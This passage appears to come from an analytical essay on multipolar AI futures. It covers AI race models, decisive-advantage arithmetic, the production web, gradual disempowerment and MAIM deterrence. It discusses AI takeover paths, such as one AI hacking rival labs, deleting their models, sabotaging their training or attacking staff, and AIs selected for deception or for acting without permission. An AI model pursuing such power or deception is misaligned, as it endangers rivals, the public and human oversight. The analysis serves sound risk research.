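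Carlsmith acknowledges that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Different owners might therefore hold out in different places, which gives some hope of variety. He adds that even locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and might be conscious, so their world need not be worthless. His examples show that ruthless owners could have an advantage, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

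### When one AI could pull away

Strategy-stealing takes time, and a rival that is too far behind may lose before it can copy anything. In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge described what one AI would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

To escape the others' checks, one AI system would need a lead and a way to widen it. Recursive self-improvement widens the lead only if each gain in ability keeps making the next gain easy enough. If returns diminish, progress slows and the others catch up. According to Millidge, the leader's capability must also double in much less time than the time by which it is ahead of its closest rival.

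Suppose A is 13 weeks ahead of B on the same path of steady doubling. A's advantage is then a factor of 2^(13/d), where d is the doubling time in weeks.

| Capability doubles every | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times |
| 1 week | about 8,200 times |

These ratios stay the same as long as both sides keep doubling at the same speed. A short lead becomes dangerous when that speed changes. If A's doubling time drops from four months to two weeks, B will reach the same turning point 13 weeks later, and by then A will have gone from 1.7 times ahead to about 90. Capability is a crude measure, and being 90 times ahead on some index might or might not be enough to win a war. But when A is only 1.7 times ahead, B is clearly still a serious rival, especially if B has stronger armed forces.

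Millidge leans weakly towards the slower end. Older arguments for a runaway AI assumed that it would think at the speed of a computer chip, in billions of steps a second, whereas today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Training a successor takes three to six months, so a 13-week lead amounts to one generation at most. Steady improvement has so far required ever more computing power, which suggests diminishing returns, and new chips and power stations take months or years to build. He admits that he may be relying too much on how AI companies work now. An AI that could learn new skills as it worked, or rewrite the software around the model without retraining it, might improve much faster.

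The leader must also turn intelligence into power before the others catch up. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be to break into rival laboratories and delete their models, or to slip small, undetected errors into their training. A biological attack on their staff might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months allows.

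Even if no single attack succeeds, a leader might win by growing faster than its rivals. If leader A started with about 1.5 times the capacity of rival B, and A's capacity doubled every 12 months while B's doubled every 13, A would have about 2.6 times B's capacity after ten years. Human empires and companies tend to become harder to run as they grow, but copies of one AI might cooperate almost perfectly, so A could keep its advantage for much longer.

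Millidge expects the others to prevent this by joining forces. He compares it to strategy games such as Civilization, in which a strong player crushes computer opponents, but human opponents notice and gang up. A leader that could beat any one rival can't beat all of them together. In his experience, these games often settle into a kind of balance between two blocs of nearly equal strength that fight forever, which would be bad for anyone living in it.

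A coalition also needs enough members. If five powers each have 20% of AI capacity, four can easily contain the fifth. But B and C together have only 40% to A's 60%, so they can't outweigh A in AI capacity even if B is willing to work with C. The United States is in A's position on computing power, though its computing power is divided among competing firms.

### A head start against many defenders

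How much a lead matters also depends on how long it takes to prepare an attack. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein modelled this in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. In their basic model, the leader's attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the lead plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. If the leader is 13 weeks ahead and the follower needs four weeks to build its defences, the attack succeeds if the leader can prepare it in less than 17 weeks.

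The chance of a single winner depends only on the lead, the attack time and the defence time. The length of the run-up to powerful AI doesn't matter, because both sides go through it. In one of the paper's examples, the average lead is 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lead is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defence 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. The numbers are illustrative, but a slow attack can cancel out a considerable lead.

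Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI choose whether to attack. A leader that loses little by failing will attack even when its chances are poor, so a heavy penalty for failure is important. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive, because the attacker has to divide its resources, beat every rival, and risk more of them striking first while it prepares. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, it would have a 59% chance of beating five and a 12% chance of beating 20. But if all the rivals used the same vulnerable software, one method might defeat them all, however many there were.

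In the model, uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack, because each AI fears that it is the slower one. This contradicts a common view in political science that rivals avoid war more easily when they know each other's strength. The results differ because the model assumes that the AIs don't bargain, so they can't use better information to strike a deal. The AIs also seek power for themselves, whereas human principals can negotiate, and many of them want other things besides power. The model also assumes that a finished defence keeps out every later attack. This assumption favours peace, and it is hard to believe when both sides keep inventing weapons.

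### Why some people prefer many AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many AIs would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI wins, people have a 10% chance of a good ruler. If there are many AIs, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people can bargain and form alliances as small countries do. Once alignment is solved, the same reasoning applies to owners. If one owner in ten would treat outsiders decently, outsiders would probably prefer having some decent owners among many to a one in ten chance of a decent dictator. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that endless war could reverse their conclusion, because people might die as bystanders.

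Supporters of a multipolar world also don't want everything to depend on one system. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, points to seL4, a small piece of software at the core of some secure computers. It gives each part of the system access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't get the rest. Mathematicians can prove that the separation holds, and vehicles protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The institute hopes societies with many AI systems could contain failures in a similar way.

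Millidge adds that people rarely get anything right the first time. Almost nobody in 2015 predicted how today's language models would work, and he thinks researchers of that time would have failed to align GPT-4 in one attempt. Later researchers managed reasonably well because they had practised on earlier systems. He was writing about mistakes in alignment, but owners can also give foolish orders to perfectly obedient AI. When one of many owners does this, the others can see the result and avoid making the same mistake. If there is only one ruler, a mistake affects everyone and nobody else has the power to correct it.

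A world of many aligned AIs also gives rivals less reason to panic. If B believes that the first to build superintelligence will rule forever, it may attack A's data centres while it still can. B can wait if it thinks arriving six months late only means losing some business. Millidge makes this point about racing, and it applies to war as well. But B has to believe that it can safely come second, and it has to judge A's lead partly from systems that A keeps secret.

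The majority could also police the rest. Millidge notes that every society contains criminals and people without a conscience, and that they don't usually take over, because most people cooperate and the police can deal with those who don't. He thinks this would work with AI only if the cooperative majority controls enough of it and attack is not much easier than defence.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants to make the second condition true deliberately. He proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology that protects people without giving anyone power over them, such as secure software and better protection against disease. Buterin was born in Russia and distrusts plans that put one government or company in charge of everyone's safety. But he isn't sure that a world of many AIs would stay that way. Ethereum's users have had to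 work hard to keep any one group from dominating the network, and he doesn't think a market alone would have prevented it. He also hopes that people can keep up with AI by merging with it, which Herd doubts will be possible in time.

Some defensive measures would be cheap. The Foresight Institute suggests, for example, that the US National Security Agency should tell American companies about the software flaws it has found. But the agency can use those flaws against other countries. As long as rival states each prefer a secret weapon to a safer internet, they will leave some known flaws unfixed. Even defences that work have a drawback, Millidge observes, because those that stop a hostile AI from sabotaging its rivals also stop a decent leader from disarming a hostile AI.

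### Competition between advisers

A mathematical result supports a milder version of the idea, in which competition protects the people who use AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. Each AI's maker chooses in advance how it will answer. The user knows these choices and makes the best use of the advice.

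Suppose two drug companies each provide an AI adviser to the same doctor, who always prescribes one company's drug or the other's. Each company wants patients to recover but also gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its own drug. These biases cancel when the companies' payoffs are averaged, leaving the patient's benefit plus a constant. If both AIs gave poor advice and either company switched to honest advice, the doctor would follow it and the patient would gain. The companies' combined payoff would then rise, so at least one of them would profit from switching, which means poor advice can't be an equilibrium.

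In general, the makers' interests need to cancel only approximately. Some weighted average of their payoffs must be within an error ε of the user's own payoff for every action and outcome, apart from a constant. In any equilibrium, the user then loses at most 2ε compared with having one perfectly aligned adviser. Collina and colleagues prove this for cases where an honest adviser could tell the user her best action, and for a version in which she tests all the advisers and then picks one.

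The condition fails when the advisers share a bias. Suppose the best treatment is sometimes rest, and the doctor's payoffs run from 0 to 1. Each company now gains 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes either drug, perhaps because the companies own shares in each other. Any weighted average of the companies' interests then favours drugs over rest by 0.2 more than it should. The smallest possible error is 0.1, so the doctor could lose as much as 0.2. Adding a third company with the same bias wouldn't reduce that possible loss.

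Collina and colleagues tested whether real models are varied enough for this to work. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, then score them again under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted mix of the 100 versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. On film ratings by real people, the best mix cut the error by about 75%. A simple average did worse on the films than the best single version, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and usually better.

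The AIs in this model are advisers that can only talk. They can't attack each other or the user, who is free to ignore them. The model also assumes that the user understands the advice perfectly and that the AIs' makers can't change course later. It gives some reason to think that a citizen would be safer with five competing AI assistants than with one, but A and B have other ways of getting what they want than giving honest advice to a third party.

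### How long the defences would last

Herd replies that defences like Buterin's could buy time against AI of about human ability but may fail against superintelligence. Defenders can repair the weaknesses they know about, but a superintelligent attacker might invent a weapon that nobody had thought of. Herd expects that once many people have AGI, some of them will soon have superintelligence.

Herd made a similar point when someone suggested a world of 100 intent-aligned AGIs, most of them run by governments and none with more than 20% of the power. The commenter argued that the AGIs would know each other's strength, so the weaker side in any dispute would give way. Herd thought this would last a few years at most. An owner could start a fight between two rivals by disguising an attack as someone else's, and an owner who cared mostly about the distant future might accept terrible losses now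 in order to control it. Another reader expected the 100 to merge quickly, since war is wasteful and some deal must be better for everyone. Herd answered that an owner who can win almost everything by eliminating the others doesn't need a deal.

He thinks a balance would be easier to keep with fewer owners, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think more rivals make attack less attractive. They are looking at different risks. With 100 owners, an attacker is much less likely to beat everyone else and rule alone than with two. But if each owner independently had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63% with 100 owners and 2% with two. Whether the larger number is safer depends on how much damage a failed attack does. The majority can survive many attempts if defences keep the damage small, but not if a single failed attack can ruin the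 planet.

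## The case that competition erodes safety and human control without a war

Even if A and B never attack each other, competition might lead them to an outcome neither wanted. Suppose B tests each new AI for six months before using it, while A tests for one. B falls behind, so it cuts its tests to a month, and then A cuts to a week. On this view, every rival eventually has to match the least cautious one. The same pressure may lead rivals to remove people from any decision that machines can make faster.

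### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

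A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another number, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

Suppose A and B are the only teams, with e at 1 and µ at 2. A's capability turns out to be 1.4 and B's 1.0. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

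If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/2, and winning is worth s to the team, so the gain is εs/2. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, for an expected loss of ε/2. Since s can't be more than 1, the gain never exceeds the loss. Both teams take full precautions, A wins, and there is no disaster.

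If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half that capability. A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.5. A wins, with a 30% chance of disaster.

If both know everything, A has to account for what B would do. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.8, and B could win with safety just under 0.2. B would do this because it gains nothing if A wins, so it prefers a one in five chance of success. A therefore drops its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. B could now draw level only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so A wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

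Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. A team with four rivals will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up less by being careless. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

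Full knowledge reduces safety when the race is close. If A were ahead by 1 or more in the example, it would take every precaution and still win. No leading AI company has such a secure lead, judging by the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were effectively tied in June 2026.

### What later models changed

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

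Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and 5% if both went no faster than safety research. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so both would do better by holding back if racing carried a steady risk of disaster above 5% a year. Even then they may not hold back, because either might still gain by getting ahead. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk is high enough, both firms racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader that pauses lowers its own chance of losing everything. At low risk both race, and in between either outcome is possible.

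Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, whereas more information made things worse in the 2013 one. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to be less careful. When firms can respond to each other, information also lets each of them see that the other is still holding back. The newer assumption is closer to how AI companies work, since they release models every few months and watch each other closely, although they do keep some systems secret.

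*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that A can't protect itself by waiting if B's AI is as likely to ruin A as A's own would be. The risk of disaster is then the same whether A races or waits, so A thinks only about who wins. This reasoning holds if somebody will build the AI anyway, and just as carelessly, but not if A's restraint would lead B to slow down or if A's own lead creates the danger.

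A reckless firm might also be the only one to suffer. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a firm always earns more in a round by developing AI unsafely. Against a safe rival, for example, it earns 2.4 rather than 1.0. But each unsafe round raises the chance that it alone loses everything at the end, so a firm can be better off being cautious even if no other firm is. This fits a company whose faulty product would drive away its customers, but not one that might start a pandemic, which would harm others too.

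*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three companies. Each divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The companies race partly because finishing earlier improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, and partly because each considers only some of the danger its speed adds.

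Those figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until racing companies spent half their computing power on capability research. The paper shows how the incentives could combine if the danger it assumes is real.

### Racing with aligned AI

How much of this still applies once alignment is solved depends on what the disaster is. Gan takes it to be AI that escapes control or pursues goals its developers didn't intend. That danger disappears if alignment works and adds no time or expense. But if a reliable method adds three months to each project, a company in a hurry may skip it, so alignment should count as solved only if developers use the method.

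Armstrong and colleagues do not specify the kind of disaster, so their model also applies when AI is perfectly aligned but other precautions are needed. A firm or state might not take the time to protect its model files from thieves, or to check whether its early-warning system can tell a military exercise from an attack. An obedient AI would point out the danger, then carry on if its owner insisted.

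Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in a state's own interest, because it makes the rival more likely to race and increases the risk of catastrophe. They reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state should race because slowing down only hands victory to its rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could create the contest it fears by racing. However, much of their case depends on AI escaping human control, and that part is weaker where alignment works.

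### The production web

Andrew Critch worries about a decline with no recognisable culprit, unlike the race models, where the culprit is the winner who took too few precautions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it tends to keep going whoever carries out its steps. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person.

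Critch thinks competition to produce more can erode human control. His main story, the "production web", begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, property, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Robotic factories join them, and eventually the group needs no outside supplies. One firm builds software that improves the management software, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

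Life seems good at this point, since the firms sell people plenty of cheap goods. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. The firms are hard to take to court, because courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are better off. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The firms no longer need human customers, and they use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

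Critch retells the story with changes, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating themselves and keeping up. In one version governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, so he blames competitive pressure instead of any one company. But he wrote all the versions, so the shared ending reflects his beliefs about competition and isn't evidence for them. One reader objected that the stories assume an efficiency real economies lack. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes reject automation.

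### Whether aligned firms would do this

Paul Christiano accepted that competition would lead automated firms to invest heavily and produce a great deal, but he didn't see why their owners would lose out. He argued that a firm whose AI is aligned with its shareholders can automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and reinvest most of its income, and still spend the proceeds on what the shareholders want. If oxygen were running short, aligned AI would work hard to secure it. Well before that, an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

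Critch answered that the board would have told the AI to stop holding such meetings. At first the AI checks its plans with the board regularly. Other companies drop these checks and move faster, so the board drops them too, though the AI warns that it will serve the board less well without them. Each board chose every step itself but dislikes the result. They all wish the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

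He also treated alignment as a matter of degree. 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero, so a tiny imperfection could matter after enough decisions. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its owner happy with each decision, while drifting further from what the owner wants, is misaligned, which is the problem alignment research is meant to prevent.

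Christiano thought the cost of staying loyal to people was also small. Suppose everyone earns the same return on savings, and owners save 99% of their income on average. An owner who saves only 95% and spends the rest on human welfare would still have about 69% of their original share of wealth after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Christiano's own rough estimate was a loss of about half.

Critch thought the danger would come earlier, from a group inside one society that cares only about growth. He argued that the rest of that society and its foreign rivals would find it easiest to gain influence by investing in this group or copying it. Christiano asked why the group would grow faster than people who want a good future and also invest, but he didn't get a convincing answer.

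If AI is intent-aligned in the strict sense, Christiano has the stronger argument about the full production web. A board doesn't want its members to suffocate, and its AI wouldn't let this happen without warning them. But a milder version of the problem remains, because each AI serves its owner and not everyone else. Suppose 100 firms can each gain 3 by polluting a river, and each polluter causes 10 in damage, split evenly among all 100. A firm that pollutes gains 3, and its share of the damage it causes is only 0.1, so it pollutes. If every firm does this, each gains 3 but suffers 10 in damage, a net loss of 7. Perfectly aligned AIs would explain this to their owners, but each would still recommend polluting unless the owners could make a binding agreement.

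### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story is about what companies do to their owners. Most people own little of any company, and the risk described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) should worry them more. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears, and voting and buying may lose much of their influence too.

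In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People can buy what they need mainly because their work is worth something. If AI replaces that work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and producers respond more to what those owners want. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose to firms that don't. Workers also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes them even easier to replace.

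States also depend on people. They built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so when people lose power in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

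All of this can happen even if every AI system is aligned. Aligned AI doesn't protect people who own no AI, because it serves someone else. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and for ordinary citizens that seems right.

They also think humanity as a whole could permanently lose power, which is much harder to show if alignment works. Owners may let AI make every business decision and still decide how to spend the profits, much as a rich family lets a fund manager choose its shares. If owners could always ask for an explanation or stop the AI, they would lose power only where doing so put them at a disadvantage against rivals, which leads back to the dispute between Christiano and Critch.

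Citizens may also keep more power than the argument suggests. Some governments funded by oil neglect their people, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rights that people secure before their work loses its value might therefore last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. A long pause in progress would give people time to notice what was happening and respond.

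### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Selection requires only differences between individuals, some way for traits to pass to successors, and traits that affect how well their holders spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Companies and armies will keep and copy the systems that help them win, and Hendrycks expects those systems to be good at replacing people, deceiving others and gaining power, even if nobody intends this.

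A small advantage would be enough for AI systems that act without asking permission to become the majority. Suppose they start as 1% of all systems, and their numbers grow 10% faster each month than those of the systems that ask. If nobody intervenes, they will outnumber the others in about four years.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to ideas. Harmful ideologies used to be limited because those that ruined their followers lost the people who spread them. Ideas that AI systems pass on have no such limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Nobody planned for the trait to spread, but it did little harm, and companies now usually suppress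 it by training their public models not to behave this way.

Hendrycks predicts that AI will become misaligned even if it starts out aligned, which conflicts with the assumption that alignment is solved. If developers can test for loyalty and copy it exactly, selection has no variation in loyalty to work on. Owners also do much of the selecting, as dog breeders do, and they have strong reasons to discard an AI that disobeys them. They might select AI that only seems loyal because they can't tell the difference, but reliable alignment would remove that problem too.

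Even if every AI obeyed its owner, competition would still select among the owners. Those who tell their AI to grow as fast as possible may gain on those who tell it to be kind, which is Carlsmith's worry about competing values.

### What would stop the drift

Owners may avoid these dangers if they can make deals. Carl Shulman, who helped develop the 2013 race model, argued against Critch that good alignment would prevent most of the production web's dangers. He reasoned that honest AI advisers would warn governments that they were heading for disaster, and that a handful of governments control enough of the world economy to act. He allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, and that the situation would change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would give up control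 step by step until humanity died out this century. He wanted more research on how AI-run institutions could bargain. Another researcher replied that aligned AI could do much of that research itself.

Where owners can't make deals, a rule that binds every competitor could replace them. In Gan's model, one company's good behaviour achieves much less than such a rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and they would have no reason to race, though foreign rivals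 could read the discoveries too. Firms could also escape national rules by moving to whichever country is most relaxed, as they do in Critch's story. A rule between A and B would need a treaty or a credible threat behind it.

Greater wealth makes some kinds of caution easier. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, today's entire world output would be 0.01% of the new total. Owners could then keep everyone comfortable with almost no loss of competitive position, if they wanted to. But wealth can't shorten a safety test that takes six months. A can wait that long and keep its lead if B is a year behind, but if they are level, A will fall behind unless B waits too.

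## The case that a few powers can restrain each other by threats or agreements

A and B can make each other wait by threatening to wreck each other's most ambitious AI projects, or by agreeing on limits and checking that both sides keep them. The United States and the Soviet Union used both threats and agreements with nuclear weapons, and many proposals for AI borrow from that history.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

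*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known proposal based on threats. It argues that a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate to everyone else. A rival that expects other states to try to stop it has less reason to begin. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

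If alignment works, B no longer has to worry that A's AI will escape, but B still has to worry about an AI that does exactly what A wants. A also loses a reason for caution, because its own AI can't turn against it. MAIM then depends more on A's fear of sabotage.

B could escalate in steps, starting with spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to watch most AI companies. B could then sabotage the project covertly, by bribing or blackmailing an employee to tamper with the training data, or by making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so A might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. If covert methods failed, B could openly delete code, or knock out cooling systems and power stations. The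 next step would be missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Under MAIM, B acts while A is still building its AI, whereas under nuclear deterrence B retaliates after A attacks. For the threat to deter A, B therefore has to detect the project in time, and A has to know what would provoke B and believe that B would act.

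Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. But they think the standoff will need maintaining, and want states to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from smugglers. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

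### What the threat requires

The proposal gives no payoffs, but the invented payoffs used earlier for a surprise attack can show how likely B must be to stop a bid for dominance in order to deter A. Victory is worth 4 to A, peace 3 and ruin 0. Suppose a failed bid is worth 2, because B has wrecked A's data centres and set it back by years. If B has a chance s of stopping the bid, A's expected payoff from trying is 4(1 − s) + 2s = 4 − 2s. This is less than the 3 A gets from peace only when s is more than one half.

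To stop the bid, B has to notice it in time and then sabotage it. If B has an 80% chance of noticing and a 70% chance of then succeeding, its chance of stopping the bid, s, is 56% and A should hold back. If A hides the project well enough to cut B's chance of noticing to 60%, s falls to 42% and the bid is worthwhile.

B must also be willing to act. Let q be the chance, in B's view, that A's project would end in B's defeat, and w the chance that sabotage would start a ruinous war. Either outcome is worth 0 to B, and avoiding both is worth 3. If the sabotage is sure to work, B can expect 3(1 − q) from doing nothing and 3(1 − w) from sabotage, so it should act only when q is greater than w. B might quietly spoil a training run on suspicion alone, because that is unlikely to start a war (w is small). It would fire missiles at a nuclear-armed rival only if it was fairly sure that it would otherwise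 be defeated.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that B could recognise a bid for dominance. According to *Against racing to AGI*, nuclear weapons stay much the same from year to year, whereas advanced AI keeps changing. A could raise the share of its AI research done by machines from 20% to 30% to 40%, with no single step alarming enough to push q above w. MAIM also works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it, and there may always be someone who has not heard about it.

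Hendrycks and colleagues answer that B can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. Publishing the steps of escalation would also make an attack harder to misread. A would then know how B will respond, but would know less clearly what it must not do. The obvious red line is the start of recursive self-improvement, but there may be no particular day on which anyone crosses it, because Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be the early stages of self-improvement.

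Leaders might also not take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would put q near zero. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they cite a 2025 post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They add that a state that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba.

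Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The episode shows that governments consider preventive attacks but may decide against them when the rival is much weaker and has no bomb yet.

Software progress is harder to sabotage than a building. Better algorithms and chips let developers get the same ability from fewer chips, and *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence could slow AI but not permanently stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. B's spies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips. At the slow end of that range, a training run that needs that many chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the fast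 end, it would need about 28 in two years, and B's spies would probably miss a room with so few.

The reply is that the standoff doesn't have to last forever. Hendrycks and colleagues say it shouldn't persist for decades, and they hope AI inspectors will eventually check smaller sites by reading a project's code and reporting only whether it complies. If they are right, MAIM could still work for a limited time despite the objection, though nobody knows whether that would be two years or 20.

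A could also try to protect its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would fail, because no data centre above ground can survive a hypersonic missile. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data centre would be difficult to cool and harder to expand, and B could sabotage it during construction.

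That is a good answer about missiles, but A may only need to defend against spies and hackers. *Against racing to AGI* expects state-backed projects to have much better computer security than today's companies, with large numbers of AI systems finding and fixing flaws. It notes that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even in wartime. If A can keep out B's spies and hackers, B has to choose between bombing A and doing nothing. Threatening A's other assets, as the proposal suggests, has the same drawback because it raises w.

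Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that MAIM needs A's security to be strong enough to keep small groups such as C from stealing the AI, but weak enough for B to see what A is doing and disrupt it. Both requirements are part of the strategy, since states are also supposed to guard their model files against rogue actors.

The remaining danger is escalation. In an example from *Against racing to AGI*, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training an advanced AI in a certain data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work, and fires missiles at the data centre. Fewer people would die in such an attack if data centres were remote, and better cyberweapons might make missiles unnecessary. But the rival might still treat a missile on its territory as the start of a war. Chip factories are also proposed targets for sabotage, and many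 of the most advanced ones are in Taiwan, which the United States and China might fight over even without a dispute about AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless count carefully designed deterrence among the alternatives to racing, though they are less sure of it when they discuss it in detail in *Against racing to AGI*. They say that deterrence and racing would both raise the risk of nuclear war, and that they can't tell which would raise it more. The main advantage they see in deterrence is that it could give states time to prepare for more powerful AI, but they prefer cooperation to either deterrence or racing.

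### Making it safer to come second

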